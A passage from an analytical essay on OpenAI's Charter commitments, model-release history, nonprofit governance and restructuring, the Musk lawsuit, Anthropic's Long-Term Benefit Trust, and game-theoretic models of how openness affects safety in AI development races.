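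The financial pressure would be enormous, because investors would have funded a product that OpenAI was about to abandon. Lévesque (2026) argues in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies, whatever their legal structure, end up resolving such tensions in favour of financial interest. That claim is sweeping, but if it holds for any commitment, it probably holds for a promise to stop competing when close to success. Competition law might also be an obstacle, since authorities tend to be suspicious when one large company agrees to stop competing with another.

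The promise is logically consistent with the premise that OpenAI must be at the frontier. A developer can try to lead and still step aside if someone trustworthy gets ahead, and the promise means more from a strong competitor than from one with nothing to give up. In practice, though, OpenAI can always use the premise as an excuse to carry on. If it needs leading capabilities to influence how AGI affects society, it loses that influence by stopping, unless the other project gives it a say in return for its help.

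The promise is harder to reconcile with the fear of concentrated power. If the careful developers all join the leader, one project ends up far ahead, which is what OpenAI's founders had feared from Google. The Charter's only safeguard against this is that the project must be value-aligned. The merger should appeal to someone who worries most about a rushed and faulty AGI, but anyone more worried about a seizure of power has good reason to prefer the race.

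### What OpenAI released, and the reasons it gave

OpenAI first withheld a model for safety reasons in February 2019, ten months after the Charter. It announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text it was given, but published only a small version. The announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, said that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate abuse, and quoted the Charter's forecast that OpenAI would publish less. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

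Safety is a believable reason here, because OpenAI had no product for GPT-2 to compete with and it eventually published the weights. But the dangers it described were well short of catastrophic. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the episode "a misplaced worry" that nevertheless led OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successively stronger systems so that society can adapt to each one. He is probably right about GPT-2, but its harmlessness is little evidence about far more capable models. Iterative deployment also differs from what OpenAI did in 2019. OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in stages, but it has kept the weights of nearly all its leading models since then private.

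In June 2020, OpenAI launched GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, as a hosted service. It described the model's design and training in a detailed paper but gave three reasons for not releasing the weights: selling access would help pay for its research, few people could afford to run such a large model, and it could respond to misuse more easily if the model ran on its own computers. The first reason is commercial and the last is about safety. Either would have led to the same decision, so we cannot tell from the record which mattered more. OpenAI did need the money. It had created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026).

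With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI stopped publishing the science as well. Its technical report omitted the model's size, design, training data and computing power, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important later. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly. OpenAI had predicted in the Charter that it would publish less, but not that competition would be the main reason. Its prediction about safety research was more accurate, since it published a long account of GPT-4's risks and its efforts to reduce them.

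At the end of January 2025, someone on Reddit asked Altman whether OpenAI would release model weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just attracted worldwide attention with a powerful open-weight model. Altman replied that he personally thought "we have been on the wrong side of history here" (copied by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025, to his blog). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him and that a new open-source strategy was not its highest priority, though people often quote his answer as a confession by the company. He also didn't say what the mistake had been, and it could have been a failure to share power or to keep up with DeepSeek.

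OpenAI's reasons for releasing the weights, given two months later, were mostly about customers. In a statement that Willison (2025) also reproduced, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said startups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, run them on their own machines and keep full control of their data. OpenAI then postponed the release indefinitely in July over safety concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

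OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), anyone may use them under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and the larger one runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and nearly matches o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI was then selling as a service. Altman told the press that OpenAI wanted to "get AI into the hands of the most people possible", as Fortune (2025) reported, which sounds much like what it said in 2015. But two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept its weights private.

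OpenAI followed this in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that sort text according to a safety policy the user supplies. More recently it has concentrated on hosted products. The releases it listed on its website between 22 September and 4 November 2026 include several versions of GPT-6 and an image generator, but no open-weight model.

OpenAI defends other developers' freedom to publish weights, which it can do without publishing its own. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that OpenAI joined those companies in July 2026 in signing an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. The signatories argued that such models strengthen competition and can reduce risk. According to the text on Microsoft's website, they also called for targeted legal measures against people who unlawfully extract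 value from closed models.

### The principles of 2026

On 26 April 2026 Altman published five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They overlap with much of the Charter but leave out significant parts of it.

| Subject | Charter (2018) | Altman's principles (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | Avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate it | Resist it by giving everyone access and making key decisions democratically |
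| A careful rival close to AGI | Stop competing and start assisting | No equivalent |
| OpenAI's own position | Must be at the cutting edge | Buy and build huge amounts of computing infrastructure |
| Publishing research | Most of it for now, less later, but more on safety | No commitment |
| Changing course | Not mentioned | Expected, with an explanation each time |

Altman comes closest to the old promise when he says he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That could mean a joint pause, but everyone would carry on afterwards. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, noticed that the promise was missing and connected this with strong competition from Anthropic and others. Altman gave no reason for dropping the most demanding commitment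 in the earlier document, which is a poor start to his promise to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change".

On concentrated power, he returned to the argument of 2015. He wrote that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or power will be decentralised among people, and that OpenAI wants to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". But the plan leaves OpenAI as one of the few companies that control the most capable models. People would mostly be using a service that OpenAI controls, so they could hardly use it to restrain the company. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) also raises the possibility that OpenAI, itself a powerful company, may be opposing concentrated power because it fears regulation.

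OpenAI has not made clear whether the Charter still applies. The copy on its website in June 2026 still contained the promise, and the introduction still described "the principles we use" and said the Charter "will guide us" throughout the development of AGI. But earlier that month, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that "five core principles" guide its work. These are Altman's principles, and he did not mention the Charter when he introduced them. On the plainest reading, OpenAI is still committed to the promise because it has never withdrawn it, but a rival would be unwise to rely on that.

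On 8 June 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Built for broad benefit: our plan*, which does not mention the Charter either. They divided OpenAI's history into a research phase, a product phase and a third phase, now beginning, in which the main task is to make advanced AI cheap and easy enough for everyone to use. OpenAI's goals for this phase are to build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the economy, and give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI".

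The two men also wanted an international organisation that could coordinate the leading developers and slow them down when necessary, because the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". A slowdown that binds everyone is fairer and would also restrain careless developers, but it requires governments and rivals to agree. OpenAI could have kept the Charter's earlier promise without their agreement, though it would have had to resist those incentives on its own.

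OpenAI has since argued more strongly for slowing down, but has not proposed to step aside. In September 2026 Altman wrote that "pacing" AI did not mean stopping it and that competitive pressure should never justify recklessness, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. In the same statement he warned against letting any single laboratory gain outsized power. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, he and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They wanted many companies to succeed rather than one to win, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That preference would be a principled reason to drop a promise to help one project finish first, though they did not present it as one.

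They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to commit to the same. This goes further than the Charter in one respect, because it applies even if no careful rival exists. But as with the Charter, OpenAI decides for itself whether the condition, here the loss of human control, has been met.

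In the essay, OpenAI did return to openness about capabilities, which Bostrom had mixed feelings about. It decided to publish how its models' perplexity changes over time, although the figures are commercially sensitive. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI considers it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ.

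## Whether nonprofit control makes a developer safer

OpenAI usually decides for itself when its promises apply, so it matters who makes those decisions and what they stand to gain. Its founders thought a developer with no owners to pay would accept delay, expense or even a rival's victory when safety required it. Caution often costs money, and the people who expect to receive that money have a reason to resist it.

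Even if this is right, profit is only one reason to hurry, and Alexander never said that money motivated his careless Dr. Amoral.

### How nonprofit control is supposed to work

An American charity may pay salaries, but it may not distribute its surplus to private individuals. Its board members cannot take a share of the earnings, as Gioino (2026) notes in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. The ban does not prevent generous pay, such as the raises Altman proposed on the morning of OpenAI's launch.

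The directors of an ordinary company work mainly for its shareholders, while the directors of a nonprofit owe their loyalty to its mission. If a nonprofit's directors neglect that mission, the state's attorney general can take them to court on behalf of the people the nonprofit is supposed to help. In OpenAI's case those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

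Directors also need ways to enforce their decisions, and the most important is the power to dismiss the chief executive. When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, it capped their profits, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit.

### Musk's bid for control and the profit cap

In autumn 2017 OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money, but not on who would control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, control of the first board and the post of chief executive. In an email of 20 September, which OpenAI later released, Sutskever wrote for himself and Brockman that these terms would give Musk a path to absolute control over AGI, although they had started OpenAI partly to prevent an AI dictatorship. Sutskever also questioned why Altman cared so much about becoming chief executive. Musk replied the same day that he would stop funding OpenAI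 until the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit.

In February 2018 Musk forwarded an email whose writer proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla so that the car business could pay for the research. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused to give Musk control, and he left the board that year after contributing $38 million (International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*).

Because OpenAI was a nonprofit, it had no shares, so Musk could not buy a majority and needed his colleagues' consent. This is some evidence that a nonprofit is harder for one person to take over. It is little evidence that a nonprofit is more or less cautious, because nobody in the dispute was proposing to slow down.

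OpenAI set up its for-profit arm without Musk in March 2019, under the control of the nonprofit's board. The first investors could earn up to a hundred times what they put in. Critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, including former employee Page Hedley, describe the arrangement in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). OpenAI reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's licence, so the nonprofit could in principle have decided not to sell AGI.

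The cap on investors' returns affected who would get the money more than it affected how careful OpenAI was. Until their returns reach the cap, investors gain from faster growth just as ordinary shareholders do. A cap of a hundred times the investment removes only the reward for extreme success. That might matter when a company is about to build AGI, but it hardly affects a decision about next month's product.

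### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there. Sutskever signed it too, though he had voted for the dismissal. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

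The directors used their legal power to remove Altman, but they could not keep OpenAI running if its staff went to Microsoft, which also supplied its computers. *The OpenAI governance transition* concludes that the board's control always depended on the support of employees and other stakeholders. The employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, since they were about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. Many also trusted him, and the directors had given them little reason to distrust him.

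It is less clear whether the directors were acting for safety. OpenAI's summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, safety was at least part of why the board lost trust in him. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how a board would choose between safety and profit, though it is good evidence that a board can lack practical control over a company it legally controls.

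### What the attorneys general obtained in 2025

The crisis started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors added pressure in late 2024 by providing $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company with no cap on profits, Gioino reports.

That December OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would own shares and run charitable projects, but it would no longer oversee the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, objected. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

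It still removed the profit cap. OpenAI explained that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many AGI companies, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Investors wanted the cap removed, which suggests they thought enormous profits were possible. If competition were going to keep profits below the cap, as OpenAI's explanation presumably assumes, keeping it would have cost them almost nothing.

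The attorneys general let the conversion go ahead on 28 October 2025. The table compares the new structure with the old one. Not For Private Gain is the main source for the old structure.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit's board | A separate company board | A company board that the nonprofit appoints |
| What comes first | The mission | At best, a balance with shareholders' interests | The mission alone on safety and security, otherwise a balance |
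| Investors' profits | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| The nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
| Control of AGI | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47% (OpenAI's *Our structure*). The Foundation's control does not depend on how many ordinary shares it owns, because it also holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Gioino describes the Foundation as giving up 74% of its control, but that figure is the portion of ordinary shares held by others.

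Other shareholders can still dismiss directors. Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate of incorporation lets them do so by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carried one vote, then at the original holdings they could reach two-thirds without the Foundation only if Microsoft joined them, along with the owners of about 40 of the remaining 47 percentage points. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. These rules protect the Foundation fairly well against a takeover of the board, but a director who wants to keep the job still has a reason to please investors.

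The attorneys general gave the most attention to safety. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but not serve on the board. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to changes such as a sale of control or a new mission for the company.

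The committee can also order protective measures after a launch, which is useful only while OpenAI keeps the model's weights private.

OpenAI also told both attorneys general that the new company would use the principles in its 2018 Charter, which include the promise to stop competing with a careful rival. The omission of that promise from Altman's April 2026 principles therefore does not by itself cancel it. However, Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation and so does not legally bind the company. Rewriting the Charter is also not on California's list of changes that require 21 days' notice.

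### Who watches the directors

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). The nonprofit did try to impose its will in 2023, but the outcome supports his doubts. The new arrangement is also vulnerable because every Foundation director except Kolter joined the company's board. The attorneys general required one more director to leave the company's board within a year, but most of the Foundation's directors will still be overseeing themselves. They will receive annual training on how to keep their two duties separate.

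If these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's powers could make the company less accountable by shielding its management from large investors. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to defend against a takeover by Musk.

The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour speed. Its shares will pay for its charitable work, including a $25 billion commitment to health and to making society more resilient to AI. It will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would make the company worth about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. This puts the Foundation in much the same position as any other shareholder, even though no private person receives the money.

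OpenAI's tax filings show a similar shift in its stated mission. In early versions, OpenAI said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", but it had dropped that sentence by the filing for 2020. In the filings for 2022 and 2023, it referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity". In the filing for 2024, released in November 2025, it shortened the statement to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Most commentators noticed the loss of "safely", but OpenAI also removed "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been in every earlier version and was closer to the founders' argument.

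Gioino reports that Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofits who noticed the change, told readers it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if their mission did not mention it. He is partly right, though the California agreement requires directors to put the mission first on safety questions. A director could argue that releasing a risky medical model quickly would benefit humanity, and a court would have little basis in the mission statement alone for disagreeing. It would have somewhat more in the Delaware Department of Justice's description of OpenAI's mission, which includes safe development.

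### What the court decided in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit might have established how far a nonprofit can turn commercial. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI responded that Musk himself had supported commercial structures.

After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury found on 18 May 2026 that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)) and dismissed the claims. The first question on the verdict form was about the deadline, and after answering it the jurors did not have to consider whether OpenAI had broken its obligations, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI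 had betrayed its mission.

Musk promised to appeal. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on these claims, because a losing party normally cannot appeal until the whole case is over. As of August, according to Mondaq, she had not granted one and he had not filed a notice of appeal. On 26 November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. An appeal that reached the Ninth Circuit that summer is from a different case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

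Musk's competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims are still before Gonzalez Rogers, who appointed a mediator in July. A separate competition case brought by Musk's companies is due to go to trial in Texas on 15 March 2027, but neither proceeding will resolve the question about the charity.

The result does show a weakness in relying on outsiders to enforce a mission. The cut-off dates for Musk's claims fell in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, so a donor who waited to see how the for-profit arm would turn out was too late to sue. That leaves the attorneys general as the main enforcers. They have reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks the 2025 conditions, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, but they have many other charities to supervise and less technical knowledge than OpenAI.

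### Whether a nonprofit can pay for frontier AI

OpenAI's main defence of its changes is that it could not have built advanced AI as a pure nonprofit. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports the company's argument that such systems require far more capital than a traditional nonprofit could raise. If so, a developer that refuses investors will be free of commercial pressure but irrelevant, and less scrupulous companies will build AGI.

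OpenAI's fundraising supports the claim about money, since a charity is unlikely to raise as much from gifts as OpenAI has raised from investors. The 2015 donors gave much less than they had pledged, and OpenAI later put total donations at about $130 million. In March 2026 alone it raised $122 billion from investors, more than 900 times as much, at a valuation of $852 billion (SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*).

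That does not justify every step OpenAI took. Microsoft invested billions while the profit cap was in place, so OpenAI could raise a great deal of money under it, though perhaps not hundreds of billions. The argument also holds only if a safety-minded developer has to be at the frontier. Nonprofits could instead build small models for research, as Ai2 does, or test the leading companies' systems. But they would have less influence over what those companies do in the last months before AGI, and they would have no leading model of their own to withhold if it proved dangerous.

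Raising the money makes it harder for OpenAI to be cautious. SmartAsset reports that OpenAI expects to spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, so it can afford a long pause only if investors keep funding it. The policy that keeps OpenAI relevant therefore also lets outsiders withhold what it needs, much as its staff and Microsoft could in 2023.

OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public are a small test of how it handles this pressure. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially filed draft papers but had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Altman later ruled out a listing that year, calling it "ill-advised" amid concerns about AI safety, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). The delay looks like the restraint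 the founders hoped for, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, since it could still raise money privately and AI stocks were volatile.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic tried to protect its mission without a nonprofit parent. Its founders, former OpenAI researchers who worried that OpenAI was not developing AI safely, set it up about five years ago as a company with investors. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board's directors, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

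Anthropic's trustees are better insulated from their company's share price than the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth depends on OpenAI's. But they influence safety less directly, because they choose directors, while the Foundation's committee can stop a release itself. Anthropic's founders also keep considerable power. A company whose members are initially the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. That protects Anthropic from impatient investors, but it may not reassure people who fear a seizure of power.

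The trust did not stop Anthropic from seeking more investors. In October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public, weeks after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of the most advanced models. The offering could raise as much as $100 billion, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public*. The call and the offering are not necessarily inconsistent, since a company can want everyone to slow down and still need money while no one is slowing down. But the offering suggests that a developer with disinterested trustees still has to compete for capital.

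If Anthropic turned out to be more careful than OpenAI, the reason might be its trust, or it might be that its founders already cared enough about safety to leave OpenAI and set up a trust. Comparing OpenAI with its earlier self is no easier, because between 2019 and 2025 it not only changed its legal form but also gained a hugely popular product and thousands of employees, and faced much stronger rivals.

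Catastrophes are also too rare to show which legal form is safer. If a better form cut a developer's annual chance of causing one from 2% to 1%, the developer's chance of going ten years without one would rise from about 82% to about 90%, so a handful of companies with clean records would be unsurprising under either form.

Records of individual decisions would be more informative. Not For Private Gain calls on the attorneys general to require OpenAI's safety committee to document its reasons for important decisions, such as whether to release a model. If the committee repeatedly blocked profitable models against the company's wishes, that would be evidence that nonprofit control makes a difference.

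## How openness changes the race between developers

A developer without shareholders still has rivals, and if they are close behind, it may not be able to be very cautious without losing its lead. Bostrom argued that openness makes this worse, because a developer that publishes its methods helps its rivals stay close. He first made the argument in a technical report in 2016, the year after OpenAI's launch, and revised it for a journal in 2017. The people he thanked for comments included Demis Hassabis, who had sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay in January 2016.

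### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom thought openness would speed up AI research and shrink the front-runner's lead, and that a developer with a small lead would have no time to spend on safety.

Bostrom was not very confident about how openness would affect the speed of AI progress. If a law or custom forced every developer to be open, companies would earn less from new ideas and might spend less on research. They would still have some reasons to invest, since researchers like to publish and a company can give away software to sell related services. But a single laboratory that chooses to be open probably speeds up the field. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, and Bostrom expected safety researchers to publish most of their work anyway, so more openness would speed up their work less than other AI research. He thought the overall effect on speed would be modest, however, and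 gave it little weight.

The shrinking lead worried him much more. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be near the front. Suppose designing and testing a way to control an AI takes six months and can't start until the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a one-year lead can do this work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead would lose first place to a competitor who skips it.

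A small lead also rules out safety measures that make the AI less capable. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer far ahead of the others could use the slow version until researchers found a better method.

Extra competitors are dangerous in themselves, because a single developer that goes ahead without safeguards could cause a catastrophe. If each developer near the front independently had a 5% chance of being that reckless, the chance of at least one reckless developer would be 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty. Twenty developers would also find it harder than three to reach an agreement.

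Bostrom thought openness could instead make the race less intense. Developers who expect to share fully in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety, and they can cooperate more easily. Openness today might create that expectation if it became a firm custom, or if developers made promises they could not easily break. OpenAI's plan to become less open later was poorly suited to creating that expectation.

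He also thought openness would let outsiders help with safety and make it less likely that a small group would capture all the benefits. But he judged that a closer race would worsen the control problem and probably raise the existential risk from political failures too, since a world with many powerful actors might fail to coordinate against new dangers.

### Whether future people count

This judgement assumes that existential risk, which threatens everyone who might ever live, matters most. Bostrom noted that openness looks better to someone who cares mainly about people now alive. Almost 1% of them die each year, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths, so they have a strong interest in getting it soon.

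Suppose that superintelligence would prevent all later deaths unless it caused human extinction, and that openness would bring it forward by a year. That would save almost 1% of the people now alive. But if openness also raised the chance of extinction by two percentage points, it would cause about twice as many deaths among them, on average, as it prevented. So even someone who ignores future generations should reject openness if it adds more than about one percentage point of extinction risk for each year gained. For someone who counts future people equally, a year's delay hardly matters, and a much smaller added risk would be too much.

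People now alive might have another reason to prefer a close race. Most of us would gain far more by going from no share of an enormously rich future to a small one than by going from a small share to a large one. If a close race makes it likelier that everyone gets something, a self-interested person might accept a little more danger. An earlier superintelligence might also prevent other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which would be a benefit on either view.

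### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modeled the race mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

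Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity* towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage D (Armstrong and colleagues write it as Δ). If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − D, so that is roughly what it gains by undercutting. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Undercutting pays only if

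s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of up to D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more. Above D/e, the follower has a reason to cut corners and overtake the leader. Armstrong and colleagues give this result without showing the steps.

Suppose D is 0.2 and e is 0.5. If the leader takes every precaution, the follower can win with safety just under 0.8, which gives it an expected payoff of just under 0.8, compared with 0.5 from losing. So the leader has to take fewer precautions. Once the leader's safety falls to 0.4, the follower can expect 0.2 whether it undercuts or not, so the leader can stop there. The risk of disaster is then 0.6. The table shows what might happen if the developers became more open.

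| | Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (D/e) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Openness halves the lead | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Openness also cuts enmity to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the two sides would have to disagree about whether openness reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Openness makes the race safer only if it does. If it halves the lead, for example, it has to more than halve the enmity. The exception is a lead so large that it exceeds the enmity. A developer with such a lead already takes every precaution, so it can give away part of the lead without reducing safety.

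Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries as one way to reduce enmity, along with building trust and merging projects. I doubt that publishing alone would reduce it much. A company that gets a rival's code for free may still badly want to beat the rival, and enmity between governments has causes that have little to do with AI research.

### More teams and more information

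In the full model, each team draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability matters a lot and a team gains little by skipping precautions. The table gives the average risk of disaster under three sets of conditions, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
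|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the risk rises because the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. But more teams lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3% for two teams but about 1.3% for five.

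Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are always safest when they know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own. But if enmity is low and skill does not matter much, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, as in the last column, so the claim in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know does not always hold. "Information" here means knowing how strong each team is, not having its code, so the finding bears more on openness about capabilities, such as OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures, than on releasing weights.

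The model leaves out several things that matter to the dispute. In it, outsiders cannot find faults in a team's AI, although letting them do so is one of the main arguments for openness. The race ends when somebody wins, so the losers' systems never hurt anyone. Luck plays no part. Precautions always slow a team down, whereas a real developer might find that a more controllable system is also a better product.

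### What later models change

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model of two competing states, the state with the higher score wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × gap)),

where the gap is the difference between the scores and m measures how *decisive* the race is. With a gap of 0.2, the stronger state wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% of the time if m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the stronger state always wins, as in the older model.

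Luck generally makes the race safer, because a state has little reason to drop a precaution if doing so barely improves its chance of winning. Luck also changes the finding about information. When states learn each other's capabilities, some find that they are far apart and race less hard, while others find that they are close and cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive. They quote Albert Einstein as saying in *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

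So it matters how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is a new version of an existing one, because developers know how to turn effort into results. AI companies have made much of their recent progress by scaling up known methods, so I would guess that their race is fairly decisive. Publishing the methods probably makes it more decisive, because rivals then have less to discover by luck.

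They also relaxed the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. The more the eventual loser's precautions affect the risk, the more dangerous the race becomes, since precautions protect everyone but slow down only the state that takes them. This counts against openness if openness means that many losing developers have systems powerful enough to cause a disaster.

A race can become less dangerous as it gets closer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled a race between states that can use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the follower is only moderately hostile, or is not very capable, it holds back unless it catches up, so helping it catch up adds to the danger. But if it is very hostile and not far behind, it takes risks to get ahead, and the danger falls if it catches up. In this model, if openness helps the follower catch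 up, it could make a bitter rivalry safer and a milder one more dangerous.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also identify a problem with sharing safety techniques, a kind of openness that almost everyone likes. A safety technique makes a dangerous technology less dangerous, but people may then use a technology they would otherwise have left alone. They find that this added use can cancel or even reverse the safety benefit. On their model, sharing safety techniques might not be the unambiguous good that Bostrom called it if developers are currently holding back their riskiest systems. The effect would be weaker where developers would have gone ahead anyway.

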